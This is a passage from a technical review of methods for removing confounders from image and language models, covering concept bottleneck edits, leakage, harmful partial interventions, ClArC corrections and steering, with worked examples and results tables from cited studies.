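| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions (AUC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

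The paper describes the concepts-only models as comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That description is generous, because the models lose 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.085 in AUC on ISIC.

### How influence gets around the edit

The network can also use the residual term to compute its answer, and editing the concept weights doesn't change that term. Suppose every training photograph of a keyboard also shows a cat. An activation has two numbers, $k$ for keys and $t$ for a cat, each 1 or 0. The concept part gives "keyboard" a logit of $2k+2t-3$.

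The user sets the weight of "cat" to zero, which leaves $2k-3$. Now even a keyboard with a cat gets a logit of only −1, because half of the evidence has gone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore rescale the remaining weights until their total size is what it was before, and the formula becomes $4k-3$. If the residual term is $1.5t$, the complete model after the edit is $4k+1.5t-3$. The table gives the probability of "keyboard":

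| Photograph | Concepts only, before the edit | "Cat" removed | Removed and rescaled | Removed and rescaled, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and cat | 73% | 27% | 73% | 92% |
| Keyboard alone | 27% | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| Cat alone | 27% | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The explanation now shows a weight of zero for "cat", but a cat in the photograph still raises the complete model's logit by 1.5. Before the edit it raised the logit by 3.5, so more than 40% of its influence remains. A user can detect this remaining influence by comparing the model's outputs for photographs with and without a cat, or by switching off the residual term and checking which answers change.

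Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried the same edit in ten cases where a class appeared alongside one thing in training and another in testing, such as tables photographed with dogs and then with cats. They removed the known confounder and rescaled the weights. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% without the residual term and from 65.7% to 71.3% with it. As expected, the edit usually helped more without the residual term (it raised accuracy more in six cases and less in three), but ten cases are too few to say how much a residual term usually reduces the benefit of the edit.

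People can find such confounders without being told about them. Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited nine models. For each model, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for one class and removed those that seemed out of place. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per model and took 34 seconds.

| Change to the model | Accuracy, concepts only | Accuracy, with residual |
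|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Concepts removed by users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Fine-tuning on pictures from the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Every participant improved the models on average, and the gain was almost the same with or without the residual term. These models took their concept vectors from text. In the CIFAR tests, vectors from text had covered the task better than vectors from labelled pictures, so the residual term may have had less to add here.

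Yuksekgonul and colleagues also argue that the residual term contributes mainly when the concept part is unsure, and that it then corrects mistakes. They tested this on ordinary CIFAR pictures, which gives little evidence about photographs in which a confounder misleads the model, the cases an edit should fix.

### Rewriting a skin-cancer classifier

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, combined a search for unknown confounders with a bottleneck that users can correct. The search was justified by an earlier finding they cite, that a classifier reached an AUC of 0.73 on pictures in which the lesion was completely covered.

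The search begins with a heat map for each picture in a sample of the training data. A program transforms the heat maps to bring out differences in their patterns, joins each to its picture and groups similar pairs. A person then examines and names the groups. For a ResNet-50 trained on two large collections of skin photographs, the groups included dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets.

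To correct the classifier, Yan and colleagues:

1. computed concept activation vectors for these five confounders and for 12 clinical concepts, with 70 pictures that show the concept and 70 that don't;
2. replaced the network's last layer with one that calculates the answer from the concept scores and can express its reasoning as logical rules;
3. wrote down which concepts the classifier must ignore, for example "never use rulers";
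4. trained the new layer with a penalty on its sensitivity to those concepts.

The penalty is $\lambda_2(\partial\hat y/\partial s_d)^2$ for each forbidden concept $d$ and each training picture, where $\hat y$ is the output and $s_d$ is the concept's score. In the experiments, $\lambda_2=1000$ was enough. With this value, a derivative of 0.5 with respect to the ruler score adds 250 to the loss, and a derivative of 0.01 adds 0.1.

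For the test they assembled 3,576 real photographs into five datasets. In the training part of each, every picture of one class had the same confounder, and in the test part that link was gone. The table gives accuracy over both classes:

| Confounder, and the class that had it | Original network | Concept scores, no correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
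| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The correction for dark corners, a single rule, raised accuracy on melanomas from 23.5% to 85.0%. The correction for hairs also clearly helped. The other gains were small, and the one for rulers was well within the variation between training runs. Translating the network into concepts without correcting it made hardly any difference.

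Another comparison, on the dark-corner data, is evidence against simple edits. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method of removing the weight in a linear layer and rescaling gave 57.2%, worse than leaving the network unedited. Yan and colleagues found that it harmed the benign class. The penalty that Yan and colleagues proposed did even worse on a linear layer (47.1%) but reached 83.1% on a small neural network. It is unclear why the linear layer failed.

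The same method, when set to ignore dark skin, raised the AUC on patients with dark skin from 0.579 to 0.600, an increase barely larger than the variation between runs.

The researchers already knew what the confounder was when they set one rule for each dataset, so their work does not show whether dermatologists would pick the right rule. It is also unclear what the 12 clinical terms in the corrected classifier mean, because Nicolson and colleagues later found vectors of this kind unreliable.

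### Adding or deleting concepts without full retraining

Deleting a concept from a full concept bottleneck model normally means training it again, since both halves have adapted to the old list. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, estimate the retrained weights with a single step. If $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss after the change, $\theta$ the old weights and $H$ the matrix that describes how the loss curves, the estimate is

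$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta-H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

For example, a model with one weight might minimise $\sum_i(\theta-c_i)^2/2$ over the concept labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives $\theta=0.5$. A doctor then corrects one 0 to 1. At 0.5 the new loss has a slope of −1 and a curvature of 4, so the weight moves by 1/4 to 0.75. Retraining would give the same value. In a neural network the loss has a more complicated shape, so the step only approximates retraining.

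The method first updates the part of the model that predicts concepts, then the part that predicts the answer from them, because the first update changes the second part's inputs. It can correct concept labels, remove training examples or delete whole concepts. Deleting a concept makes the model smaller, so the old and new weights no longer correspond and the formula can't compare them. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the deleted concept's place until the end and fill it with zeros, which contribute nothing to a linear formula.

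Removing a concept from the knee X-ray model took 259 minutes by retraining, with an F1 score of 0.845, and 2.4 minutes by editing, with a score of 0.840. Removing ten concepts from the bird model took 87 minutes by retraining, with a score of 0.781, and 0.6 minutes by editing, with a score of 0.779. The edit thus took less than 1% of the retraining time, although the paper's text gives the figure as 22–30%. The close scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the edited model matches the retrained one, because removing even the ten most influential bird concepts lowered the F1 score by only a little over 0.025. Two models could therefore score alike and still disagree on many cases.

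Hu and colleagues work out only the deletion of concepts, and say that insertion follows directly. That seems optimistic, because a single step is most accurate when the old weights are close to the new ones, and a new concept has no old weights to start from.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) gives the concepts as words to a language model, which predicts the class, so a user can correct, add or remove concepts, or give general guidance, by writing a sentence. But the user can't see how the language model combines the concepts, a step that the bottleneck was supposed to make readable.

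### Leakage

An edit can fail even in a model without a residual term, because a concept score may carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from encoding anything else.

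Suppose a score above 0.5 means "bone spur present". The network gives 0.9 to patients with spurs at hospital A, where most cases are severe, and 0.6 to those at hospital B, where most are mild. Both scores correctly indicate a spur, but they also encode the hospital. If the logit for severe arthritis is $20\times(\text{score}-0.75)$, the predicted probability of severe arthritis is 95% for these patients at A and 5% for those at B. When a radiologist corrects a missed spur in a patient at hospital B by setting the score to 1, the probability jumps to 99%, as if the patient came from hospital A.

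Deleting a concept fails in a similar way. If the score for "fur" also encodes whether a cat is present, removing "cat" from the vocabulary doesn't stop the model from using that information.

A designer can look for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which the model exceeds that limit. If the limit is 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from information outside the concepts. The measure doesn't work for models with a residual term, which may legitimately exceed the limit, and it misses leakage in models that stay below it.

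*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests whether a model's concept scores carry information besides the concepts themselves. It takes the concepts least related to the label and trains two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and one from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier predicts much better, the scores carry extra information. The paper's example is a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

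A model can have low leakage because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two variants with richer concept representations scored about 0.1. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so correcting a concept wouldn't change the prediction.

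### Remedies for leakage, and their price

Independent training is the simplest remedy. The second half learns from true concept labels, so it cannot learn to use information hidden in the scores. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the same principle to text. The first stage describes the picture in a caption, and a separate text classifier learns to predict the label from the caption. Another option is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second half uses it. In the hospital example, rounding would give the two groups of patients identical scores.

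Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores that vary less around those values can carry less information about anything else. The fixed values are also the numbers a correction should insert. In ordinary bottleneck models with unbounded scores, designers pick a typical high or low score from the training data, which is arbitrary. Almudévar and colleagues report that interventions work better with the penalty than with existing alternatives.

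All of these remedies limit accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete. If the true concepts permit only 80% accuracy, a model without leakage can't exceed 80%. A designer who wants more has to add concepts or accept a residual term, which acts as a side channel. Koh and colleagues had already suggested training this side channel not to use the existing concepts, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that removes concept information from it through adversarial training.

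### When correcting one mistake makes the answer worse

A user with 50 concepts to check will probably correct two or three, which can be worse than correcting none. Suppose the output is $2A-2B$, and the model wrongly predicts that both concepts are present. The errors cancel, so the output is correctly 0. If the user corrects $A$ but overlooks $B$, the output falls to −2.

A residual term can also make a user's correction harmful, because the residual stays the same when the user corrects a concept. The second half of the model then receives a combination of concepts and residual numbers that may never have occurred in training. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when two conditions that others had proposed as safeguards hold almost perfectly. The first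 condition is that the residual contains what the concepts lack, and the second is that each concept's information is in its own score.

They measured the harm on the bird photographs, using models with a residual term and 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models with ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. Training the models to do well with every concept corrected turned this into a decrease of 0.0019. Even so, in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

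Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for harmful steps. During training, the program corrects a random set of concepts, corrects one more, and penalises any increase in the loss:

$$\bigl[\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S\bigr]_+ .$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss with the set $S$ corrected, $i$ is the extra concept, and the brackets set negative values to zero. If the extra correction raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.46, the penalty is 0.06. With this penalty, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

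These percentages overstate the problem because they count every increase, however small. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. But both figures are averages over all the photographs, and a correction that barely changes the average may still make the answer wrong for a particular bird. The harm also grew as the concepts explained less of the task.

### Bottlenecks in language models

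Image models with bottlenecks now come fairly close to ordinary networks in performance, as De Santis and colleagues showed. Language models are harder to build this way because no short list of concepts covers everything a text can be about. The position paper *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of language models.

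*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt at such a model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters and comes from Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words. The team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a vocabulary of more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

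The concepts sit between the main network and the layer that predicts the next piece of text. That layer receives the sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, so every logit is exactly the sum of their contributions. If a word's logit of 4.0 consists of 2.5 from the concept "medicine", 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual, suppressing "medicine" lowers it to 1.5. Users can make such changes without retraining the model.

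The Steerling-8B team reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison doesn't isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance, because the amount of training differs too. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the layer lowered performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the residual.

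Even when the logit splits exactly into concept contributions and a residual, the unnamed concepts and the residual may also encode medical information, as the residual term did for the cat. A user who suppresses the "medicine" concept in such a model should therefore check the text the model produces as well as the concept's contribution.

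## Correcting the model through its internal concept directions, and checking that the correction worked

A concept bottleneck model gives each concept a score that a user can edit. An ordinary network has no such scores, but a concept activation vector can serve a similar purpose. If the vector points in the direction the activation moves when a ruler appears in a photograph, a designer can change how the later layers respond to that direction without changing the rest of the network. The designer needs access to the network's internals and some examples labelled for the confounder, in this case the ruler.

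*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first two methods of this kind, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). P-ClArC removes the direction from every activation, and A-ClArC adds it to every activation during fine-tuning. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) added RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's response to the direction.

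### Penalising sensitivity to marked pixels

The penalty comes from right-for-the-right-reasons training, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017. The user marks the pixels that should not matter in each training picture. In its simplest form, the training then minimises the usual loss plus

$$\lambda\sum_{j\in M}\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2,$$

where $M$ is the set of marked pixels, $f(x)$ is the output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yan and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty on concept scores.

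Marking pixels is slow, and some confounders aren't confined to one part of the picture. If one group's X-rays are brighter than the others, the confounder affects every pixel, and marking them all also penalises the network for using the bones. A concept activation vector avoids this problem because the user only has to say which pictures contain the confounder.

### Projecting the direction out: P-ClArC

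P-ClArC works like this:

1. Choose a layer and compute a vector $v$ of length 1 from photographs with and without the confounder.
2. Average the activations of the photographs without it. Call the result $z$.
3. Insert a step after that layer which replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v+(v\cdot z)\,v .$$

4. If necessary, fine-tune the layers after the new step and keep the earlier ones frozen.

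*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) advises taking the photographs in step 1 from a single class. If most photographs with rulers show melanomas, a vector computed from both classes will partly represent melanoma.

The formula is the projection used for erasing a concept, plus a term that sets the score along $v$ to its average for clean photographs. Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a_1$ for the irregularity of a skin lesion and $a_2$ for a ruler, and the melanoma logit is $a_1+2a_2-1.5$. The average of $a_2$ is 1.2 in photographs with a ruler and 0.2 in those without. A photograph of a harmless mole next to a ruler has the activation $(0.3,1.2)$, which gives a logit of 1.2 and a probability of 77%. P-ClArC with $v=(0,1)$ changes the activation to $(0.3,0.2)$, which gives a logit of −0.8 and a probability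 of 31%. Setting $a_2$ to 0 instead would also lower the logit of a typical photograph without a ruler by 0.4.

P-ClArC changes every photograph, including those without the confounder. This does little harm if the confounder's direction is at right angles to the directions the task needs, but these directions often overlap. According to *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), ClArC methods can cause large losses in accuracy because the confounder's direction is strongly related to that of the class. The paper proposes suppressing the confounder's direction only under set conditions, such as when the photograph appears to contain a sticking plaster or when the network predicts a particular class.

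### Adding the direction everywhere: A-ClArC

A-ClArC uses the same formula, but $z$ is the average activation of photographs that do contain the confounder. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) writes both methods as $a'=a+\gamma(x)\,v$, where $\gamma(x)$ is the amount that brings the score of input $x$ to the chosen average.

If every activation looks as though it came from a photograph with a ruler, rulers no longer help the network tell the classes apart. Fine-tuning is essential because the network will at first tend to label every photograph "melanoma".

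The network may unlearn only part of its dependence this way. In the example, the second number, $a_2$, is now always 1.2. If the logit is $a_1+wa_2+b$, only the sum $1.2w+b$ matters during fine-tuning. It starts at $1.2\times2-1.5=0.9$ and has to fall to −1.1, the value for a clean photograph in the original network. Gradient descent changes $w$ by 1.2 for every change of 1 in $b$. If nothing else changes, it stops at $w=1.02$ and $b=-2.32$. Once the program stops adding the ruler, a real one still raises the logit by 1.02, about half as much as before. Dreyer and colleagues cite this indirectness as one reason to penalise the sensitivity itself.

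### Penalising the sensitivity: RR-ClArC

RR-ClArC fine-tunes the layers after the chosen one with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{usual}}+\lambda\left(\nabla_a\bigl[m\cdot f(a)\bigr]\cdot v\right)^2 .$$

$f(a)$ is the list of class outputs, and $m$ contains one weight per class. With a single output, the term in brackets is the conceptual sensitivity from TCAV. It is 2 in the ruler example, so the penalty is $4\lambda$. Training can lower the penalty only by making the output depend less on $v$. The chosen layer and all earlier ones stay frozen, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by encoding the ruler in a different direction.

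If all the weights in $m$ are 1, sensitivities can cancel. For example, sensitivities of +2 for "melanoma" and −2 for "harmless" add up to 0, so the penalty is 0. Dreyer and colleagues found that choosing each weight at random from +1 and −1 for every photograph works better. In this example, the penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages to 8, the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

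A designer can also correct selected classes. In Kim and colleagues' study, a doctor wanted a model of eye disease to give one type of aneurysm less importance for grade 1. Giving that grade a weight of 1 in the penalty and the others a weight of 0 would do this. To stop the aneurysm from favouring grade 2 over grade 1, the designer would give those two grades weights of +1 and −1, which penalises the sensitivity of the difference between their scores to the aneurysm.

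Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by adding timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Similar features are valid evidence for some other classes, such as "digital clock". A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on those classes, but RR-ClArC did not when applied only to "tench".

### How well the three methods worked

In two other tests, Dreyer and colleagues brightened the hand X-rays of one age group and hid a barely visible message in the pixel values of images of one class of skin lesion. The fourth confounder, visible collars, was already present in photographs of celebrities. People with visible collars in these photographs are rarely blond, and the network used collars to judge hair colour. The table gives VGG16's accuracy on clean test images and on images with the confounder. The vectors came from a formula that, like PatternCAV, is equivalent to a difference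 of averages.

| Method | Brightened X-rays | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.2% / 34.9% | 68.7% / 43.5% | 93.7% / 82.8% |
| Right for the right reasons | 78.8% / 49.8% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 93.7% / 91.2% |
| P-ClArC | 78.9% / 77.4% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 56.6% / 60.8% |
| A-ClArC | 77.8% / 69.0% | 75.2% / 49.5% | 67.7% / 60.9% | 93.0% / 90.4% |
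| RR-ClArC | 78.8% / 77.7% | 74.3% / 57.0% | 68.5% / 62.6% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

Penalising marked pixels did not help with the brightened X-rays, as expected, but worked well for collars. P-ClArC matched or nearly matched RR-ClArC on two confounders but severely degraded the hair classifier. RR-ClArC was the most reliable method and added about 20% to the training time, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

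Across three networks and four confounders, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by more than three percentage points in four of the 12 cases, and by 5.5 points in the worst. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the method does no significant harm to clean accuracy, which is true for VGG16 but too generous overall.

The correction depends heavily on the choice of vector. For VGG16, the cosine similarity between the vector and the average activation change caused by adding the confounder was above 0.9 for the correlation-based vectors and below 0.6 for the normals of linear classifiers. Projecting out a vector with similarity $c$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of that change, which is 80% for a similarity of 0.6 and 44% for 0.9, so even a well-aligned vector can leave much of the confounder in place. RR-ClArC also worked best with the correlation-based vectors.

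### Delzer and Bender's comparison

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with very little data, as a hospital might have. Four of their five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the confounder and 98% of the other lacked it. This left two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the confounder but only 2% of the other did, which left one such group.

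The datasets were:

- Squares: drawings of a small red square. The task is to tell bright squares from dark ones, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: photographs of celebrities who smile or don't. The confounder is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond: photographs of celebrities with and without blond hair. The confounder is gender.
- Camelyon17: tissue samples with and without breast cancer. The confounder is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
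- Follicles: the 1,507 ovary images from the work on counterfactual knowledge distillation, with the size of the follicle as the confounder and no artificial imbalance.

Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 for each version and then tried to repair each network. They compared the two ClArC methods with counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images that a teacher has labelled, and with two methods that don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, here usually 32 images in all. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.

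Ordinary accuracy gave no hint of a problem. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on balanced test images was 1.8%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images when the designer knows the correct group of every training and validation image:

| Data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation | DFR | Group DRO |
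|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 63.0% | 81.0% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
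| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| **Average** | **22%** | **48%** | **61%** | **63%** | **36%** | **48%** |

RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the worst group every time, and on average did almost as well as counterfactual distillation. P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO, but it is much faster. Computing the vector took seconds, whereas fine-tuning usually took one or two minutes. None of the methods is dependable enough for a medical classifier, because accuracy on the worst group often remained below 70%.

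The comparison favours counterfactual distillation. Its teacher was a network trained on data with groups of equal size, while the other methods used only the biased data. Delzer and Bender argue that a human expert could replace the teacher, but, citing fairness, they did not give DFR the extra held-out images its inventors recommend. Both also helped develop counterfactual distillation, so the study's results for the ClArC methods are more independent.

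### Group labels and unreliable tuning

Every method in the table except counterfactual distillation needs labels showing which images contain the confounder, and designers rarely have them. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images whose heat maps look alike. A person then has to identify the group whose heat maps show the network using the confounder.

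SpRAy worked very well for Squares but produced no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. For symmetric Smiling, it put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern, such as a black bar across some tissue images or the background colour behind the celebrities. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the group boundaries by hand on a plot.

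RR-ClArC suffered most from the poor labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 66.7% to 45.8% on Follicles and from 54.9% to 34.7% on asymmetric Camelyon17, below the uncorrected network's in both cases. On symmetric Squares it rose from 53.6% to 75.2%, although SpRAy's labels differed from the true ones for only three of 1,000 pictures. Such a small difference in labels can't explain the jump, which probably reflects unreliable tuning.

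RR-ClArC has many settings, including the layer, the type of vector and the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender searched penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million and chose the settings with the highest average accuracy over the four groups of validation images. With two images in a minority group, each image counts for 12.5 percentage points of that average. A network that classifies the minority images at random gets all four minority images right one time in 16, so a search over 100 such networks would find about six with perfect accuracy on both minority groups.

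The search sometimes chose settings that were not the best on the test images. On asymmetric Blond, inserting P-ClArC's projection after the first layer worked best on the validation images, but the sixth position worked best on the test images. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC setting had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, while the same setting with another type of vector would have reached 81.1%. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to search. A designer with only a handful of minority examples should therefore fix most settings in advance and look for more such examples, especially for validation.

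Delzer and Bender used a single architecture, only two classes and one known confounder at a time, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

### Steering and concept ablation in language models

In a language model, designers most often use a concept direction for steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the activation while the model writes:

$$a'=a+\alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the concept more prominent in the text, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it less prominent. The weights don't change, so the designer can undo the correction at any time.

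Steering changes how much of a concept appears, but it does not necessarily make the model ignore the concept. In the ruler example, subtracting 0.5 from the second number of every activation lowers every melanoma logit by 1, but a ruler still raises the logit by 2. Steering can therefore help a user who wants less flattery, but making a job-screening model disregard gender requires a method that removes the gender differences between applicants, such as projection.

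Concept ablation fine-tuning, from 2025, uses projection during training only. It addresses a model that is about to learn something unwanted from new training data:

1. Find directions for the concepts that the model should not learn to rely on.
2. During fine-tuning, project these directions out of the activations.
3. After fine-tuning, remove the projection and use the model normally.

Suppose an output is $w_1a_1+w_2a_2$, where $a_2$ represents the unwanted concept. If a projection sets $a_2$ to zero, the gradient for $w_2$ is also zero, so fine-tuning leaves $w_2$ unchanged and has to fit the data through $w_1$. This prevents new dependence along that direction, but any dependence from earlier training remains in $w_2$ and affects the output again when the designer removes the projection. The model can also still learn to use the concept through a direction that the designer missed.

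### Why a direction that reads a concept well may change it poorly

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, investigated why steering along an accurate concept vector often has little effect. They measure a concept by the total probability that a language model gives to words associated with it. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along $v$, the change in that probability is approximately

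$$\varepsilon\;\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r,Jv).$$

Here $Jv$ lists how fast each word's logit changes along $v$, and $r$ is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability $p$. (The formula applies to tokens, which may be parts of words.)

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the step affects the output as a whole. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is $q$, responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.40 for $q=0.2$ and 0.03 for $q=0.001$. The last factor, alignment, is high when the step raises the logits of the concept's words more than those of other words.

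For example, suppose three words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the first belongs to the concept. If the step changes their logits at rates of 2, 0 and −1, the capacity is 1.04, the responsiveness 0.40 and the alignment 0.91. Their product is 0.38, so a step of 0.1 raises the concept's probability from 0.20 to about 0.24. If the rates were 0, 2 and −1, the capacity would be higher, at 1.35, but the alignment would be −0.26, so the same step would make the concept less likely.

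Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They sorted cases by whether capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each high or low. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

Few directions have high capacity. A layer's activation has thousands of numbers, but the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model. A classifier can detect a concept from any direction along which the examples with and without it differ, including many that later layers hardly use. Vectors computed from a difference of averages had 26% more capacity than those from linear classifiers.

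The direction that best promotes a concept also changes with the text. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another text kept at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for that text. A single concept vector may therefore work in the texts that a designer tries and fail in others.

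To get better vectors, Shafran and Geva trained what they call causal probes, linear classifiers that could use only directions with high capacity. Accuracy in detecting the concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the median steering score, which combines the concept's presence with fluency, rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma). However, causal probes often did only about as well as a difference of averages, which is much simpler to compute.

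The study mostly measures how well a vector promotes a concept, but a correction usually has to suppress one. Its word lists would also miss a concept that a text expresses in ordinary words. The lesson about capacity still applies to corrections, because projecting out a direction that later layers don't use won't change the output, however well the direction detects the concept. Before making a correction, a designer can test the vector by moving some activations along it by the usual distance between examples with and without the concept. If the output changes no more than it does for a random direction of the same length, the designer needs another vector or another layer.

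### Why the vector behind the correction is a poor test

A P-ClArC correction can hardly fail a test that recomputes the TCAV score with the original vector $v$. P-ClArC resets each activation's component along $v$, so moving an activation along $v$ before that step can't affect the output. The sensitivity is therefore exactly zero for every input, even if $v$ has nothing to do with rulers.

Suppose a ruler moves the activation by $(0.6,0.8)$, while the designer's vector $v$ is $(0,1)$. In the original network, the ruler raised the melanoma logit by $0.6+2\times0.8=2.2$. After P-ClArC, it still raises the logit by 0.6 through the first coordinate, even though the sensitivity along $v$ is zero. A vector computed from new photographs would be close to $(0.6,0.8)$, and the sensitivity along it would reveal the remaining effect.

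With RR-ClArC, a low sensitivity along $v$ mainly shows that the training met its objective, because Dreyer and colleagues computed their TCAV scores with the same vector they used in the penalty. For the skin lesions with a hidden message, VGG16's score after correction was 0.49, close to the neutral value of 0.5, but its accuracy was still 57.0% on images with the message, compared with 74.3% on clean ones.

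A penalty can also reach zero on every training example while the output still depends on the confounder. Let $u$ be the amount of ruler in an activation, 0 in all clean training photographs and 1 in all those with a ruler. Suppose the fine-tuned network adds

$$2\,(3u^2-2u^3)$$

to the melanoma logit. The slope of this function is $12u(1-u)$, which is zero at $u=0$ and at $u=1$, so the penalty is zero for every training photograph. Yet a ruler still raises the logit by 2, as it did before the correction. The usual loss even rewards such a function, because rulers still predict the label in the training data. Real activations vary more than this, which makes a perfect escape unlikely, but a partial one is possible wherever the training examples leave a gap.

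Anders and colleagues also point out that, with any method that adds a penalty to the loss, a good-looking explanation after training does not guarantee that the network uses the right features. Other researchers have changed networks so that their heat maps show almost anything while their predictions stay the same.

### Checking the corrected model

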